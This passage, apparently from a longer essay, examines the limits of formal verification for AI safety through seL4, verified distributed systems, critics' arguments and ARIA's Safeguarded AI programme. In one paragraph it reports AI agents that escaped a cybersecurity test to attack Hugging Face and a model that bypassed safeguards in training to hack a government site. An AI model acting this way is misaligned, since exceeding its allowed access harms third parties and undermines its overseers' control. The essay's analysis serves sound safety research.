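Small models can also be crude. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can give strong assurance for it within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But a simple radar can't tell a cardboard box from a dangerous obstacle, so the car may brake hard for the box and get hit from behind.

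### A kernel proved correct on an idealised machine

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Researchers later proved that the kernel also protects integrity, so that programs can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, so that they can't read it.

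These proofs cover any program that might run on the kernel, including one written to break it. They can do this for the same reason the tank equation covers 10^72 schedules. In the model, a program can affect the kernel only through a limited set of requests and the memory accesses that the hardware permits.

Researchers then found that ordinary operations have effects that the seL4 hardware model leaves out. In 2014, Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules and found that in 110 of them, accessing one part of memory could change data in another. In January 2018, several teams disclosed the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, which can expose secret data through differences in how long operations take. The model includes neither the electrical disturbance between memory cells nor the exact time an operation takes.

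The stated assumptions treat these two omissions differently. The proofs assume that the hardware works as specified, so the integrity theorem doesn't apply to a machine with a memory chip that changes data on its own. In their list of assumptions, the seL4 developers acknowledge that the hardware model does not capture every channel through which information can leak, and that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing. That proof shows only that secrets won't leak through the channels in the model.

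Neither discovery revealed a mistake in the proofs, but secrets could still leak. In the stuck valve example, the plant's model lacked an action, the email, whereas the seL4 model included the relevant actions, ordinary uses of memory and the processor, but lacked some of their effects. Engineers who listed every reachable action would therefore still need to know every way each action could affect the facts they care about.

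This supports the argument for a globally correct model, since few people would have thought that electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells mattered to a proof about software. But the remedy may not require a complete model of a processor. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, suggest that a proof could use a highly abstract model of the hardware. The proof would have to identify the shared parts of the processor that affect timing, then show that the kernel divides them between programs or resets them when it switches programs. It would not need to predict exactly how long anything takes. The difficult part is making sure that the list of shared parts is complete. ARIA notes that even the behaviour of a processor's basic instructions is typically described only in documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that surface when two processors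 behave differently.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Proofs can also fail for more ordinary reasons than physics. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which let several computers store and share data consistently even when messages arrive late or out of order. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

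None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols. Each came from something outside the proof that violated one of the proof's assumptions. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that run the proofs.

The water plant would also need code like this, a small program that passes the gauge reading to the checker. If that program drops the last digit, the checker will prove that a schedule is safe for a tank holding 80 cubic metres when the real tank holds 800.

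Larger systems have more places where such mismatches can occur. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a system's perception software, planner, simulator and runtime monitor may each rest on a different interpretation of uncertainty, operating limits or acceptable risk. A proof about one component may then rely on something that another doesn't provide.

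Fonseca and colleagues also found that the broken assumptions concerned only a small part of the code that the proofs relied on, mostly where verified and unverified code meet. This is good news for verification because testers can focus on those few places.

### Who chooses the actions, and from how large a set?

The cases differ in who is acting on the system and what they can do to it.

| System | Who chooses the actions | From how large a set |
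|---|---|---|
| Device driver | Its programmer, before the check | The paths through a finished program |
| ACAS X | The system, with pilots carrying out its advice | Fewer than twenty pieces of advice |
| Verified distributed systems | Users and the network | Any messages, in almost any order |
| seL4 | Any program on the machine, including a hostile one | Any sequence of operations that the hardware permits |
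| Open-ended agent | The agent, while it searches for a good plan | A set that its designers can't list |

The driver check covers a huge number of paths and the seL4 proofs cover infinitely many programs, so the size of the set doesn't explain the record by itself. In both cases, everything the software does goes through an interface that people designed and wrote down. The driver's programmer is also not looking for flaws in the checker, and the pilot of an approaching aircraft is not looking for a position that Jeannin and colleagues overlooked.

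Verified systems have held up against people looking for flaws, as long as the interface was narrow. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified components protecting the vehicles, such as seL4, withstood the attacks.

ARIA's call covers only attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", which it considers a bounded set that could in principle be described completely. It excludes attacks that work by deceiving people, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' products or observing physical side effects. The call cites estimates that 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. If those estimates are right, most of the cost comes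 from attacks that a proof about code doesn't cover, and an agent with email and a budget could carry them out.

Designers can also misjudge what an agent can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to reports by OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems. AFP reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times) that another OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. In both cases, the agents could reach more than the people running them had assumed.

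This is harder for general-purpose systems, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, because engineers who don't know where people will use a system can't anticipate its specific hazards. When a system has a specific purpose, engineers can work out from that purpose which hazards to look for, and therefore what their models have to represent. Bloomfield and Rushby think general-purpose systems can have only weak guards, for very general properties such as obeying the law.

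### How critics and defenders read the record

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

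Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be so valuable that we would already have one if such proofs were practical. Dickson believes nobody has such a proof for any engineered system in the physical world. ACAS X is a partial counterexample, because its theorem is about the positions of aircraft rather than the internal workings of a program. But the theorem covers only a single encounter, under strict assumptions about two pilots. This fits Dickson's view that guarantees are possible about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

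Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and describes a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. The three specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems illustrate the gap between what people want and what they specify, and the memory chips illustrate the gap between the program and reality.

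He also thinks designers can't rely on an AI system staying a narrow tool, because as soon as somebody releases one, somebody else will ask it for the best action, have it answer in robot commands and run it in a loop. This weakens Skalse's drug-design example, in which the system can output only a molecule and a dose. A designer's intention won't stop a user from connecting the system to something else, so the limit has to come from what it is physically connected to.

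One critic replied that Dickson's essay attacks an impossible version of the proposals. The critic argued that Dickson considers what it would take to simulate a whole human body for years, while the proposals involve checking narrower predicates, such as whether a DNA synthesiser is making a particular pathogen. The driver tool is good evidence for this point, because Microsoft used it to find hundreds of broken rules without a theory of everything drivers do.

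Ammann makes a more practical case in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). AI models now take minutes to find security flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but each fix takes time to install, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but ordinary language models can now write some verified code when given only a specification. In a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, their success rate ranged from 27% to 82%, depending on the proof language.

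Making proofs easier to produce would help with some of the failures described above. Engineers could verify the connecting code in which Fonseca and colleagues found eleven bugs, and then the compiler and parts of the hardware. Each step would prove something previously assumed, but the new proof would rest on assumptions of its own. Eventually those assumptions would be about people, such as a contractor reading an email, and engineers would have nothing more to write a proof about. Ammann accepts that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting those right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

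The critics are right that none of these proofs guarantees what happens in the physical world without assumptions that people could break. The defenders can answer that nearly all the failures involved a broken assumption that somebody had written down or could have. This helps engineers know what to inspect, but only if the list of assumptions is short enough to check.

### What ARIA has chosen to model

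Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), might have been the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple designed it around the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Ammann now directs it. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA originally wanted to try a "gatekeeper" AI in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. These are physical systems with people in them, much more like the water plant than a device driver.

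In November 2025, the agency cancelled an £18 million award for developing the machine learning side of the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the award was meant to produce would probably soon arrive anyway. The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity. Existing projects continue to their planned end. In one, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the chains.

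The agency's stated reasons for this change are the pace of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and, in Ammann's account, a fading prospect of international agreement on gatekeepers. The change is not proof that the physical models failed, but critics who asked for a demonstration on a complicated physical system will have to wait longer for one.

ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects by October 2026, whose targets ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, independent testers attack it for a week, and everyone spends the last week on the results and the next target. If the first projects started in September as planned, the first test reports were due in late October. The agency was still accepting proposals until 31 October, with decisions due by 30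 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

The programme also funds the underlying mathematics. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, seven of them closed. Their shared aim is, among other things, to develop languages for writing sound over-approximations of many kinds of system. The whole programme ends in late 2027. Ammann names water and wastewater operations among the possible later applications, but ARIA has not announced a project on them.

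Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. These used to send their control signals over dedicated wires, and many now use the internet. A verified firewall at the water plant could limit who can send the plant a schedule, but it could not predict whether a schedule would make the tank overflow.
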